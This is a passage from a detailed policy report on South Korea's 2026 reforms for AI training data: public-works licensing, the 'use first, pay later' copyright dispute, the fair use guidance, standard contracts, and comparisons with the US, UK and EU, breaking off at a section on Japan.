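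The duty would apply to public works only once a government project made training data from them. A ministry with 5,000 old reports on its website does not have to convert them, relabel them or send them to AI Hub. The Culture ministry's January plan included a project to process public works for developers. If that project produces data after April 2027, the results should go to AI Hub unless an exception applies. This is the clearest link between the new law and the KOGL reform.

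The action plan had called for the law and had also directed the budget ministry to write the AI Hub requirement into its budget guidelines by the end of 2026 and apply it to all projects from 2027. If the ministry meets that schedule, some projects could face the requirement a few months before the statute takes effect. An agency might also care more about a condition on its next budget than about a general legal duty.

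The change to the data industry act concerns finding data rather than supplying it. The science minister may ask public institutions and private companies where their data are, so that One-Window can list them. A developer might learn from a listing that a transport platform holds accident records, but would still have to go to that platform, read its conditions and obtain the files. Public institutions must comply unless they have a special reason not to. Private companies can apparently refuse, though the law allows for money and technical help to persuade them. By August 2026 One-Window covered 88 platforms, fewer than half of the roughly 200 in the action plan, and only 15 of the 88 were private.

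## The 2026 dispute over works the state does not own

The October amendments did little for developers who want privately owned works, since copyright infringement remains a ground for keeping data off AI Hub. Public works were easier to open because institutions can license the reports they own, so the culture minister could create Type 0 and the AI type by notice. A minister cannot license a novel, a newspaper article or a pop song on its owner's behalf.

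A developer who wants to train on a novel needs the owner's permission or an exception in the law. The main existing exception is fair use, and only parliament can add a new one. The dispute arose from a new exception that the government worked on during 2026, alongside model contracts for permission and a guide to fair use.

### "Use first, pay later"

On 15 December 2025 the National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body that coordinates AI policy, published a draft action plan with 98 tasks. Task 32 covered the use of copyrighted works to train and test AI. The committee wanted ministries to prepare, by mid-2026, a change in the law that would let companies train on these works "without legal uncertainty".

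Press accounts differ on which law the committee meant. Park (2026), in *South Korean creator, copyright groups oppose ‘use first, pay later’ stance*, names the AI Basic Act or a separate "AI Special Act". Asia Business Daily's *Is It Okay to Steal Creative Works for AI?* names the Copyright Act and the AI Basic Act. Both accounts describe the purpose as freeing companies from the risk of copyright suits.

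Sixteen organisations rejected the plan in a joint statement on 13 January 2026. They included the Korea Broadcasting Association, the Korea Music Copyright Association and groups of screenwriters, performers and choreographers. They called the policy "use first, pay later" and accused the government of abandoning the sustainability of Korean culture. In their view, the committee had stretched fair use to serve private companies and left creators to enforce their own rights. The Korea Newspaper Association had similarly called free or very cheap use of news "free-riding".

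The committee met ten organisations representing creators, copyright managers and the AI industry on 15 January. According to MLex's *South Korea AI council discusses AI-related copyright issues with stakeholders* (2026), the committee told them the government wanted to balance their interests. Nobody seems to have announced an agreement.

### What the committee changed in February

The final plan kept the phrase that had angered the creators, but put conditions around it.

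| | Draft, as the press reported it | Final plan, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Training "without legal uncertainty" | The same, while respecting creators who want companies to ask first |
| Works covered | No distinction reported | Different rules for works with and without a market |
| Agreement with creators | No requirement reported | "Sufficient agreement" between AI companies and creators before any bill |
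| Deadlines | Legal changes by the end of June | Proposal by the end of June, Copyright Act bill by the end of September, AI bill by the end of December |

The most important change concerns the works covered. The final action plan sets out three approaches:

- **Works with a market.** For news, books, music and broadcasts, the owner is usually known and associations often already sell licences. The government will encourage companies to buy them.
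- **Works without a market.** Owners can mark their works as closed to training. If a work has no such mark, or nobody can tell who owns it, a developer with lawful access may train on it. The developer must be open about its training data, and the government will encourage revenue sharing later.
- **AI development in the public interest.** For models such as those in the sovereign model project, the committee wants the fair use rule to work as parliament intended.

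"Use first, pay later" is therefore limited to works that have no market and no refusal mark. A company would normally have to pay for a newspaper's archive, but could train on an amateur baker's unmarked blog without asking. This is a real concession to the 16 groups, because most of their members work in industries with established markets.

What counts as a market is less clear. Most professional writing and music qualifies if the term means a market for the work itself, but very little does if it means a market for training licences, which the committee describes as underdeveloped in Korea. The examples in the plan suggest the broader meaning, but a bill would have to define the term. That definition could determine whether the rule covers a freelance illustrator who sells pictures to magazines but belongs to no association.

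The public-interest approach could also undo part of the concession. It depends on the model rather than the work, so a consortium in the sovereign model project might claim free use of the same newspaper archive that other companies have to buy. The committee did not say that fair use would always cover such a project, but it assigned the subject to a separate bill. The Science ministry was to draft that bill after consulting AI companies and creators, taking into account progress on the Copyright Act.

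The September deadline for the Copyright Act appears to have passed without a bill. 이선민 (2026) reports in *한국저작권위원회, AI시대 저작권법 개정 논의* that the Korea Copyright Commission was still preparing a seminar on reforming the Act in mid-November. The seminar's main subject was protecting actors and singers whose performances AI can imitate, including through a proposed right over digital replicas.

On 26 June, Lee Hoon-ki of the Democratic Party and nine colleagues proposed amending the AI Basic Act to say that developers may use training data other than personal data. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, describes the aim as filling a gap in privacy law. Because a novel is not personal data, a company might try to read the clause as permission to train on novels, but a court would probably want clearer wording before letting it override the Copyright Act. In early August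 the bill was still at an early stage in the National Assembly.

### The fair use guide of 26 February

Without a new exception, developers had to rely on Article 35-5, the fair use rule in the Copyright Act since December 2011. It applies to uses that the older, more specific exceptions do not cover. The use must not conflict with the normal ways of exploiting a work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests.

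The Culture ministry and the Korea Copyright Commission published a guide to how this rule applies to training generative AI. Shin & Kim summarise its account of the four factors that a court weighs:

1. **Purpose and character of the use.** It helps the developer if the purpose differs from that of the original work. A profit motive counts against the developer, and so may using pirated copies or getting round copy protection.
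2. **Kind of work.** Factual works are safer to use than novels, films, art or music, which people buy for their own sake. Published works are safer than unpublished ones.
3. **Amount used.** Copying a whole work usually counts against the developer, but this factor can favour the developer if the purpose requires a full copy.
4. **Effect on the market.** The court looks at lost sales and lost opportunities to sell licences, in existing markets and in ordinary ones that are reasonably likely to develop.

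No single factor decides the result. In particular, neither commercial training nor crawling (collecting web pages automatically) is unlawful in itself.

Asia Business Daily's *AI News-Summary Services That Swallow Entire Articles Deemed 'Illegal'* describes two of the guide's hypothetical cases, which show how the weighing works. In the first, a company developing crime-prevention technology lawfully buys films and television dramas and analyses how the criminals in them move. In the second, a company crawls entire news articles without permission and offers automatic summaries.

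| Factor | Films for crime prevention: lawful | News summaries: unlawful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Commercial, but very different from entertainment | Much the same as the newspaper's own service |
| Kind of work | Creative, which counts against the company | Factual, but with reporters' interpretation and commentary |
| Amount | Possibly whole films, if the analysis needs them | Entire articles |
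| Market | Nobody would use the technology instead of watching the film | Readers skip the articles, so publishers lose subscriptions and advertising |

The reported reasoning for both cases mainly concerns the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. The entries on the other two factors are based partly on the guide's general criteria. The film company has the stronger case even though its material is highly creative and its aim is profit, which suggests that a new purpose and an unharmed market can outweigh substantial factors against a use.

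Training on purchased material can still count as infringement. In another example, an education company pays for hundreds of digital textbooks, trains a model on them and produces new textbooks. The officials regard this as infringement because the new textbooks could take over part of the publishers' market. They take the same view of a company that trains on thousands of purchased songs and then sells a voice-conversion service.

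These cases are fairly easy because each product does one thing. A general-purpose model can summarise research, answer questions about the news and write textbook exercises, and its developer copies the articles once for all of these uses. None of the cases in the newspaper's account involves such a model, although the five consortia in the sovereign model project are building them.

The guide is also not binding. As Lee reports for Digital Today, courts will decide each case on its facts, so a developer could follow the film example closely and still lose.

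Neither side had expected the guide to be enough. The committee wrote in its action plan that companies would still be unable to judge their legal risk in advance, which was one of its reasons for wanting a new exception. In January, the 16 groups had said that the ministry's fair use guidelines, then in preparation, were not enough to protect creators. The government also added a consultation and mediation service for disputes over training, which may help small companies more than additional examples in the guide would.

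### Contracts and insurance

A licence avoids the uncertainty of fair use if the licensor owns the necessary rights. In the column *AI 경쟁력 새 기준, 데이터 라이선싱*, 이수화 (2026), a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, argues that the debate had become stuck on whether training is fair use or infringement, and that large technology companies' data deals show this approach has to change.

South Korea's Culture Ministry had four standard contracts for licensing or transferring copyright, but found that they did not cover sales for AI training well. In May 2026 it commissioned Shin & Kim to draft new ones. The firm consulted copyright owners, AI developers and data traders, as 이선민 (2026) reports in *AI 학습용 저작물 이용 기준 마련…문체부, 표준계약서 공청회 개최*.

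Under one draft, the owner keeps the copyright and licenses the work for training, and under the other, the owner transfers the copyright. The ministry put both online on 23 November and scheduled a public hearing in Seoul for 26 November, where the lawyers were to present them and take questions. The action plan had set a deadline of the end of September, but the ministry planned to adopt final versions by formal notice before the end of the year. In early December there was no sign that it had done so.

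The committee also wanted a clause on AI training in the standard contracts for writing books, setting exams and making broadcasts. That could eventually help with the exam papers that Upstage's chief executive had asked for in 2025. An exam board could ask a writer for training rights when it commissions a passage, instead of trying to find the writer ten years later. Someone would still have to find the writers of passages in older papers.

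Standard terms reduce the cost of negotiating, but they don't require an owner to sell or determine a fair price. The government therefore added help for buyers. The Science ministry planned a research and development tax credit for companies that buy training data, and the Culture ministry promised a system for finding out who owns a work. The action plan also called for vouchers to help small AI companies buy data.

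Choi Hongseop of Maum AI had requested insurance in July 2025, and the idea also returned to the agenda. *'AI가 저작권 침해하면 어쩌지'…AI 정책보험 나온다* (박진혁, 2026) reports that the Science ministry intended to support liability insurance for AI developers who infringe copyright. Such insurance could pay the damages if a developer lost a case, but it would not make the training lawful and could hardly compensate a company fully for a court order to stop using its model.

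If the contracts succeed, they may also narrow fair use, because lost licence sales count against it under the fourth factor. As long as nobody sells training licences for Korean novels, a developer can argue that the author lost no sale. That argument becomes much harder once publishers regularly sell licences on standard terms. Developers therefore have a reason to want a statutory exception before the market grows, and creators have a reason to build the market before an exception passes.

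### The developers' arguments

BSA, an association of software companies, argues in *AI 학습: AI 정책의 핵심 쟁점* that training does not take what copyright protects. A developer breaks text into tokens and calculates patterns among millions or billions of them. BSA's example is the Korean word *sagwa*, which can mean "apology" or "apple". After training on enough sentences, a model can identify the intended meaning from the surrounding words. Some of those sentences may come from protected books, but the model learns how Koreans use the word, which nobody owns.

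Creators can reply that the developer copies the whole book before calculating anything, and that copying is one of their exclusive rights. A model trained on enough novels may also write stories that people read instead of new novels. The pattern argument is sound for the word *sagwa* but weaker for the finished product. The fair use guide reflects this, since analysing whole works can be lawful in a crime-prevention tool but unlawful in a news service.

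BSA's second argument is that developers can't ask permission from copyright owners they can't find. Copyright arises as soon as someone writes something, so it covers restaurant reviews and blog posts as well as novels. Most of these works carry no record of who owns them, and some have several owners or none that anyone can trace.

This argument is convincing for much of the open web, but not when a company wants recordings or articles from a known seller. The final plan's best feature is that it separates the two situations, though the boundary between them needs work.

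The committee also worried that small developers might be unable to afford good data if they needed separate consent for every work, while large foreign companies have reportedly already trained on nearly everything on the internet. The 16 groups answered that the state was sacrificing individuals' property for the commercial interests of private companies. Vouchers would help small developers more directly than an exemption, which would also spare the largest companies from paying. But vouchers cost public money, and they are useless for works whose owners nobody can find.

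### The creators' arguments

The Newspaper Association holds that copyright depends on the owner's right to decide in advance whether someone may use a work. This right matters partly because it gives publishers bargaining power. A publisher that can refuse access to its archive can ask for a price, but once a company has trained on the archive, the publisher can only argue about compensation. The 16 groups warned that once unpaid or cheap use becomes normal, meaningful payment may be impossible to restore.

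Developers can answer that getting permission sometimes costs more than the work is worth. If a blog post adds 10 won of value to a training set, but finding the author and agreeing on terms costs 5,000 won, no sale will take place and the author earns nothing under a strict consent rule. Licensing can be worthwhile for a newspaper, because one contract can cover millions of articles.

Even for the blog post, "pay later" requires a payment system. The committee mentioned revenue sharing, funds and vouchers as long-term possibilities, but it set no rate and did not say who would pay or when. Until a bill sets those terms, creators of unmarked works have good reason to expect no payment.

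The groups also objected to the opt-out, which requires an owner to refuse in a form that software can read. A common method is a robots.txt file, in which a website's operator lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. A newspaper can easily write one, but a novelist who publishes on someone else's platform does not control the file. A choreographer whose dance appears in thousands of fans' videos would need the cooperation of every site that hosts them.

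BSA supports machine-readable refusals but wants them to be voluntary and developed jointly by developers and owners. The committee asked for tools that are specific and easy to use. Easier tools would help the novelist if the platform offered a setting for each book, but they would do little for the choreographer unless the refusal carried over from one copy of the dance to another.

Finally, creators want to know what developers have used, since an owner who doesn't know about a use can neither object nor ask for payment. BSA accepts disclosure in general terms, but argues that a detailed list would reveal trade secrets and that nobody could identify every protected work in a large data set. The committee chose a compromise that would require developers to keep their training data and explain it in outline. An author couldn't learn from an outline that mentions "Korean novels" whether her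 book was among them. The duty to keep the data may be more useful, because a court could then order the developer to check.

### No known objection to opening public works

There is no known record of a creators' group objecting to the opening of public works itself. The joint statement came 15 days before the government announced Type 0 and the AI type. The complaints from it that Park and Asia Business Daily report are about works owned by creators and companies.

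The groups' silence is weak evidence of support, because reporters mostly asked them about the proposed exemption. It is easy to explain, though, since a ministry that releases its own report takes nothing from a songwriter or a newspaper. Creators' interests are at stake only when a public work contains their material, as the exam papers did.

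## What government documents can add to a language model

Public works are the Korean text that the government can open with the least resistance, but the evidence suggests that training on official documents does little for a model's general ability. They are probably more useful as a source of accurate text about Korean law and administration, though there seems to be no published test comparing the same Korean model trained with and without them.

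### What official text is like

In December 2023, South Korea's interior ministry, the Ministry of Public Administration and Security, registered a set of press releases, speeches, reports and meeting plans on the government's data portal. The set is a good sample of Korean government documents. A typical press release announces a measure, names the department responsible and lists the amounts and dates in a table. A meeting plan gives the time, the place and the people attending. A model can learn many facts and a lot of formal Korean from such documents, but little about how people joke, argue or ask a friend for advice.

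The fine-tuning examples in the same set teach a model to turn official writing into something a citizen can use, while the press releases alone teach it how officials write. For example, a press release might explain in one long sentence that single people on low incomes can apply from July, at their community centre, for 200,000 won a month. The examples based on it might include the question "Where do I apply?", a one-line summary, and a notice in plain Korean.

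Developers can request the documents by date and ministry through an API, which lets one program get data from another. The date matters because without it a model cannot distinguish a subsidy limit from 2017 from the current one. The portal's entry doesn't give the size of the data set. It lists operational use as "not allowed" but describes how an operational account can raise its traffic limit, so the phrase may only mean that such use needs separate approval.

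American government documents cover a wide range of subjects. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, collected 132 million documents, including a 1951 handbook for loggers, protocols for testing vitamins, and food safety guidelines for turducken (a chicken inside a duck inside a turkey). They argue that such documents contain expert-reviewed facts, specialised vocabulary and step-by-step procedures. In the sample they measured, more than one in six documents is longer than 8,000 tokens, and documents of this length are useful for training models to follow long texts.

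Government documents vary less in style than in subject matter. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) examined 300,000 documents from their collection and found less linguistic diversity in the government part, because of its fixed terms and expressions. Bommarito and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher when the next token is harder to predict. The median was 6.29 bits for the code of federal regulations and 8.08 bits for a library of federal publications, equivalent to choosing among about 78 and 271 equally likely tokens, respectively. Part of the gap arises because entries in the code are very short, but government text clearly includes very different kinds of writing.

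### Models trained on openly licensed text

The best evidence on what such text can do comes from three 2025 collections: KL3M, Common Corpus and the Common Pile. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues assembled the Common Pile from 30 English-language sources (*The Common Pile v0.1*, 2025).

| Collection | Size | Government and legal share | Models trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL3M | About 1.35 trillion tokens | Almost all | 170 million and 1.7 billion parameters |
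| Common Corpus | 2.0 trillion tokens | 20% | 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters |
| Common Pile | 7.6 terabytes, or 1.8 after cleaning | 15.5%, or 43% after cleaning | Two with 7 billion parameters |

Much of the government text counted in these shares does not resemble a Korean ministry's report. About 72% of KL3M is company filings to the US financial regulator. The US patent office supplies half the government text in Common Corpus and 86% of the government text in the uncleaned Common Pile. Without patents, government and legal text makes up only 2.2% of the uncleaned Common Pile.

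To decide how much of each source to use, Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each large source separately, tested it, and gave more weight to the sources that produced better models. The amount of text in a source did not predict its quality well. They used only a quarter of the patents and of the documents from the Government Publishing Office, which publishes hearings, budgets and the federal government's official journal. Government and legal text fell from 43% of the cleaned collection to 8.5% of the training mix. The last phase of training used only sources they considered high quality and included no government or legal text.

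The team gave more weight to some official text, repeating British parliamentary debates and American regulatory documents six times. Both sources were too small to test separately, so their high weight reflects an assumption that small sources were good.

The clearest comparison is between models with 1.7 billion parameters, which the team trained in the same way on 28 billion tokens from each collection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. MMLU consists of exam questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most likely continuation of an everyday scene.

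| Training data | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of seven tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL3M | 26.3 | 29.9 | 36.2 |
| Common Corpus | 27.0 | 33.6 | 37.6 |
| Common Pile, reweighted | 29.5 | 39.9 | 40.8 |
| FineWeb (unlicensed web pages) | 29.1 | 48.2 | 43.7 |
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | About 29 |

The model trained on KL3M, the collection closest to pure government text, came last, beating random guessing by about half as much as the FineWeb model did. The Common Pile model matched the FineWeb model on exam questions but fell well behind on HellaSwag, which tests understanding of everyday scenes. Kandpal and colleagues point out that HellaSwag rewards text about hobbies, sports and personal experience. Their collection mostly lacks such text, and so does a ministry's website.

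Common Corpus may be better than its score suggests, because all seven tests are in English and only about half of the corpus is. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), a later comparison of nine training sets, uses only the English part of Common Corpus for this reason.

The two larger models show that models trained on a broad open collection can compete with older ones trained on unlicensed collections. Comma v0.1-1T has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens of the Common Pile. It averaged 54.7 on eleven tests, against 53.4 for Meta's first Llama model and 54.3 for MPT, both of similar size and training length. Its lead over Llama comes from two programming tests; on the other nine, Llama averaged 59.9 and Comma 58.9. A version of Comma trained on 2 trillion tokens averaged 57.4, between Llama 2 (55.8) and DeepSeek's early model (58.8).

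These competing models date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model from 2025 that is only slightly larger, scored 71.3 after training on 36 trillion tokens. The comparison shows how far a developer would fall behind by training only on this collection, though it can't separate the effect of the licence from that of the amount of text.

Langlais and colleagues trained smaller models and tested them in many languages. Their 1.2-billion-parameter model learned grammar well but very little about how events usually unfold. It picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 79.7% of the time, almost the same as Google's Gemma 3 1B (79.9%), but chose the right ending for a story only 52.6% of the time, against 59.4% for Gemma and 50% for guessing.

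Two later projects improved on these results, mostly by adding or favouring other kinds of text. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) combined openly licensed and government text with large amounts of synthetic text, which other models had written. The collection has only 211 billion tokens, but models trained on it beat those trained on the Common Pile and Common Corpus. With 1.7 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, they also beat models trained on one well-known set of filtered web pages and came close to those trained on another. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, which the added exercises covered. The collection is also less strictly licensed. It includes some government websites on a fair-use argument, and it uses synthetic text, which Kandpal and colleagues left out because its legal status is unsettled.

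The other project, *Anchored Decoding* (2026), introduced TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion parameters trained only on the Common Pile. It performed better than other open models of its size but worse than larger Comma models. Its last training phase used Wikimedia sites, open-access books and task examples, and again included no government documents.

None of these experiments measures the effect of removing government text from a full mix. A source that makes a poor model by itself may still add something useful to a varied collection. The tests also don't cover how to appeal against a tax assessment or which office issues a permit. The results show only that official text is a poor substitute for varied text.

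### How much open Korean text exists

The English results are even weaker evidence about Korean, because the supply of text is so different. Common Corpus contains 678 million Korean tokens, or 0.03% of its total, and even that share overstates the amount of Korean text, because the collection's tokeniser uses 4.7 tokens for each Korean word but only 1.5 for each English one. Korean often attaches grammatical endings where English uses separate words, but the tokeniser also seems to split Korean inefficiently.

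Korean projects have found somewhat more Korean text. The developers of KORMo, an open model for Korean and English, trained it on about 3.46 trillion tokens in the two languages. *KORMo* (2025) reports that their set of open-source Korean text supplied 5.57 billion of these, or 0.16%. They also added Korean text generated by another model, including one set of about 11 billion tokens. The *Open Korean Historical Corpus* (2025) contains 2.1 billion tokens from before 1963. Those texts are in the public domain, but the collection has a non-commercial licence, and its language doesn't represent current written Korean well.

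Large collections of openly licensed text can be built in languages other than English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) gathered 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German from 41 sources, almost 28 times as much as KORMo's open Korean set. Different tokenisers count the same text differently, but that alone can't explain such a large gap.

Naver, a private company, had a large supply of Korean text for its HyperCLOVA model. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021) describes a training corpus of 561 billion tokens, including 273.6 billion from blogs, 83.3 billion from online communities and 73.8 billion from news. Another 6 billion, or about 1%, came from a collection called Modu, apparently the National Institute of Korean Language's "Everybody's Corpus". A small company without its own blogging platform can't collect text this way.

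Public works could narrow that gap. There seems to be no token count for the roughly 11 million works that the government cleared for its five chosen teams in September 2025. They would contain roughly 11 billion tokens if they averaged 1,000 each, or 69 billion if they averaged about 6,200, as the American documents in KL3M do. That would be between two and twelve times the size of KORMo's open Korean set.

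Removing duplicates would reduce the total. Langlais and colleagues report negligible duplication in Common Corpus, but *Under the Influence* (2026) removed duplicates from a sample of about 10 billion tokens and kept only 53% of it. The results may differ because the two teams defined duplicates differently. Several agencies often post the same Korean press release, so a collection of these releases could shrink at least as much.

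The label also affects who can use the text. Kandpal and colleagues accept only works that anyone may use, change and share for any purpose, so they reject non-commercial and no-derivatives licences. Type 0 works would meet that standard if the institution owned all the rights. A Type 4 report with the AI type would not, because it is free for training only. A Korean company could train on the report, but an international collection with these rules would have to leave it out.

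### How large a model 1.56 trillion tokens can train

The AI Hub release of August 2026 is far larger than any of these open Korean sets. The model size of 70 to 80 billion parameters that Shin & Kim give for it matches an older rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter:

1.56 trillion tokens ÷ 20 = 78 billion parameters

The rule comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more text so that the trained model makes the fewest errors. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With the same amount of computing, a model twice as large can therefore be trained on only half as much text.

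The rule minimises errors for a given amount of training computing, but it does not count the computing needed to use the model afterwards. Training a model with 78 billion parameters on 1.56 trillion tokens takes about 7.3 × 10²³ operations, and so does training a model a tenth as large on ten times as much text. By the rule, the larger model should make fewer errors. But producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the smaller model needs a tenth as much computing to run. If customers generate 100 trillion tokens, running the larger model takes 21 times as much computing as training it did, compared with about twice as much for the smaller one.

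Companies with many users therefore train smaller models for much longer than the rule recommends.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule of thumb for the AI Hub release | 78 billion | 1.56 trillion | 20 |
| TinyComma | 1.8 billion | 169.5 billion | 94 |
| Comma v0.1-1T | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 |
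| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 |

Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent Korean example, a training set of 19.7 trillion tokens. Under the old rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text for a model with 985 billion parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters would get 197 tokens per parameter, about ten times the rule.

The AI Hub release equals about 8% of Upstage's training set. By current standards, that is a useful addition to a large model's training data but not enough to train one alone. The cleared public works, estimated at 11 to 69 billion tokens, would equal at most 0.35% of Upstage's total.

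Most of that total isn't Korean. Upstage used 13 trillion tokens of general English, 3.7 trillion of mathematics and code, and 1.1 trillion of general Korean. It generated 4.5 trillion tokens with other models, and synthetic text made up as much as 64% of the mix in later phases. The cleared public works would equal between 1% and 6% of the Korean part alone, which is a noticeable amount but not enough to end the shortage.

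### Accuracy on Korean law, administration and culture

A small amount of text can still matter if it contains facts that are rare or often wrong elsewhere. A model can learn ordinary Korean grammar from millions of blog posts, but one ministry notice is more useful for learning the current income limit of a housing subsidy than a thousand posts that repeat last year's figure.

The telecommunications company KT makes a similar argument for its own models. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that about 10% of their training data came from open public collections, including AI Hub and the National Institute of Korean Language. These collections contain administrative documents and transcribed conversations. A further 0.71% was academic papers, books, government documents and dictionaries. KT's developers believe this portion contributed significantly to performance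 because it helped the models with formal language and dense information.

That is the most direct recent Korean evidence, but it is weak. The 0.71% mixes government documents with three other kinds of text, and the developers report no comparison with a model trained without it. The belief is plausible, especially for questions about official procedures, but the books or dictionaries may account for most of any improvement.

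LBOX, a company that makes AI for lawyers, trains its system on statutory interpretations and administrative rulings published by the Ministry of Government Legislation, according to *South Korea to release 25 high-value AI public datasets this year* (Lee, 2026). The company also uses them as references in answers, so lawyers can check the ruling instead of relying on the model's memory. Article 7 of the Copyright Act may exempt some of this material from copyright, so the new labels matter more for the handbooks, guides and research reports that explain how officials apply the rules.

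Retrieval works better than training for facts that change often. Lee's other example is NOL, an accommodation service that uses fire agency data to show whether a hotel has sprinklers. Training on official documents is better suited to lasting knowledge, such as what an administrative appeal is or how a local council passes an ordinance.

Developers can give a small, accurate collection more influence by repeating it in the training data, as Kandpal and colleagues did with British parliamentary debates. But repetition makes a model more likely to reproduce passages word for word, which brings back the copyright risk for works under the AI type. Rewriting each document in several ways would reduce this, but the model doing the rewriting may introduce errors into text chosen for its accuracy.

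A government press release usually gets the budget and the starting date right, but its author wants the policy to look good. A model trained heavily on such text could learn to describe every programme as a success. Audit reports and parliamentary records would help balance this, as would newspapers, which developers generally have to license.

Official documents cover culture less than any other area. A model can learn the name of a palace gate or the steps of a royal ritual from them, but little about why a comment is sarcastic or how to turn down an invitation from an older colleague. Naver's blogs and forums are a much better source for that.

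A Korean team could settle some of this fairly cheaply by taking an existing model and continuing to train two copies, one on official documents and the other on the same number of tokens from good Korean web pages. It could then test both on Korean law, public services and everyday conversation. Starting from an existing model matters because small models trained from scratch on 28 billion tokens barely beat guessing on exam questions, so a test at that scale would probably miss any benefit for legal knowledge.

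## How other governments license their works for AI training

A label like the AI type matters more where developers can do less without one. In the United States, a federal agency's own reports have no copyright to license, and in Japan a copyright exception already covers much training on any work, public or private. Without a label, a commercial developer in Korea can rely on the free-use rule, which requires naming the source, and on an uncertain fair use defence. Commercial developers in Britain have no fair use defence, so the government's licence matters more there than in Korea.

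### United States

Section 105 of the US Copyright Act denies copyright protection to "any work of the United States Government". This rule still applied in July 2026, according to Plagiarism Today's *Why US Government Works are Public Domain* (2026). Copyright law therefore allows a company to train a commercial model on a federal housing report, rewrite the report or sell it, all without giving credit. Officials don't have to label each work with its permitted uses, which avoids the risk of them choosing an overly cautious label.

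The rule covers only what federal officers and employees write as part of their duties. A contractor's report can be protected by copyright, as the University of Illinois Library's *Copyright Reference Guide* explains, and the government can hold copyrights transferred to it. American developers therefore face a milder version of Korea's problem with commissioned reports.

Laws and other "edicts of government" have no copyright at any level of US government, but the status of other state and local works varies, according to Wikipedia's *Copyright status of works by subnational governments of the United States*. For example, a state tourism office may own the copyright in a guidebook that would be free of copyright if a federal park ranger had written it on duty.

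Section 105 also applies only within the United States. Ohio State University Libraries warn that other countries may protect US government works under their own laws. A Korean company that copies a federal report onto servers in Seoul therefore can't rely on section 105 alone, whereas a Type 0 label can apply worldwide.

### United Kingdom

British civil servants' work has Crown copyright and is licensed by default under the Open Government Licence (OGL). Anyone may use OGL material commercially without applying or paying, but The National Archives' *Open Government Licence* requires users to name the provider and the source. These terms are close to those of South Korea's KOGL Type 1.

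The National Archives, which manages Crown copyright, issued a guide for departments in 2024 called *Generative AI and Crown copyright*. It confirms that developers can train large language models, including commercial ones, on material under the Open Government Licence if they keep to the licence terms. The guide doesn't explain how a developer should credit a model's sources. Version 3.0 of the licence lets someone who combines material from many providers link to a page of credits, but somebody still has to compile that page.

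Developers could argue that they don't need to credit works in training copies they keep private. The University of Sheffield's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (genAI) and Copyright* advises people who train models on openly licensed works to give attribution "if any copies are shared". This reading is sensible, but it is a university's general advice about open licences and doesn't bind the Crown.

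The UK government's later *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026) do not settle the point. They ask departments to establish whether each data set may be used for training, fine-tuning, inference or evaluation, and cite the view of the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, that licensing remains an unresolved constraint for generative AI.

UK copyright law lets developers mine data without permission only for non-commercial research. The government had preferred a wider exception that copyright owners could opt out of, but most respondents to a consultation rejected it, and the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, dropped that preference.

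The British government licenses court judgments on nearly the reverse of the terms in Korea's AI type. The National Archives' *Open Justice Licence v2.0* lets a publisher put judgments into a commercial product, but it excludes "computational analysis", including indexing by search engines. The National Archives' *When you need permission* classes AI training on sets of judgments as computational analysis, so a developer has to apply for a separate licence, though there is no application fee. The courts service, HMCTS (2026), also requires a licence for computational analysis of its published hearings data.

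The stated aims are to protect personal data and the administration of justice. A program that processes thousands of divorce judgments, for example, could build a searchable record of everyone named in them. Korean judgments have no copyright, so Korea couldn't impose this control through KOGL and would have to use privacy law. The British licence doesn't override copyright exceptions, so a university researcher could probably analyse the judgments under the non-commercial exception without applying.

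### European Union

The EU's Open Data Directive of 2019 lets public bodies keep their copyright but limits how they may license it. Conditions must not discriminate between users, and public bodies may charge the marginal cost of supplying the material, according to *What the Digital Omnibus means for Open Data* (2026) by COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain. COMMUNIA also notes in *The Digital Omnibus and open data risks for open projects* (2025) that the directive encourages standard licences without requiring open ones. Many public bodies now use Creative Commons licences, but some national licences remain incompatible with Wikimedia projects. A developer who collects housing reports from several member states may have to read several sets of terms.

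The second route is the EU's pair of exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. One covers scientific research, and the other covers any purpose, including commercial training, unless the owner has opted out. Owners of online works must opt out in a form that software can read. Both exceptions require lawful access to the work, and the UK government's list of their conditions does not include naming the source.

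A company can therefore train on a ministry's published report under the general exception, whatever the report's licence says about credit, unless the ministry has opted out. It is less clear whether a ministry could justify opting out. A blanket refusal would treat all companies alike, so it might not count as discrimination, but it would be hard to reconcile with a law meant to encourage reuse. Courts have so far settled little about the exceptions.

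The first route may soon change. The Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify EU data law, would merge the directive into the Data Act. It would also let public bodies set different charges and access conditions for very large companies, as the think tank Open Future's *Openness, Power, and the Paradox of Open Data in the Digital Omnibus* describes. Open Future welcomes the higher fees but joined more than 30 organisations in opposing separate licences. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 and still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

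### Japan

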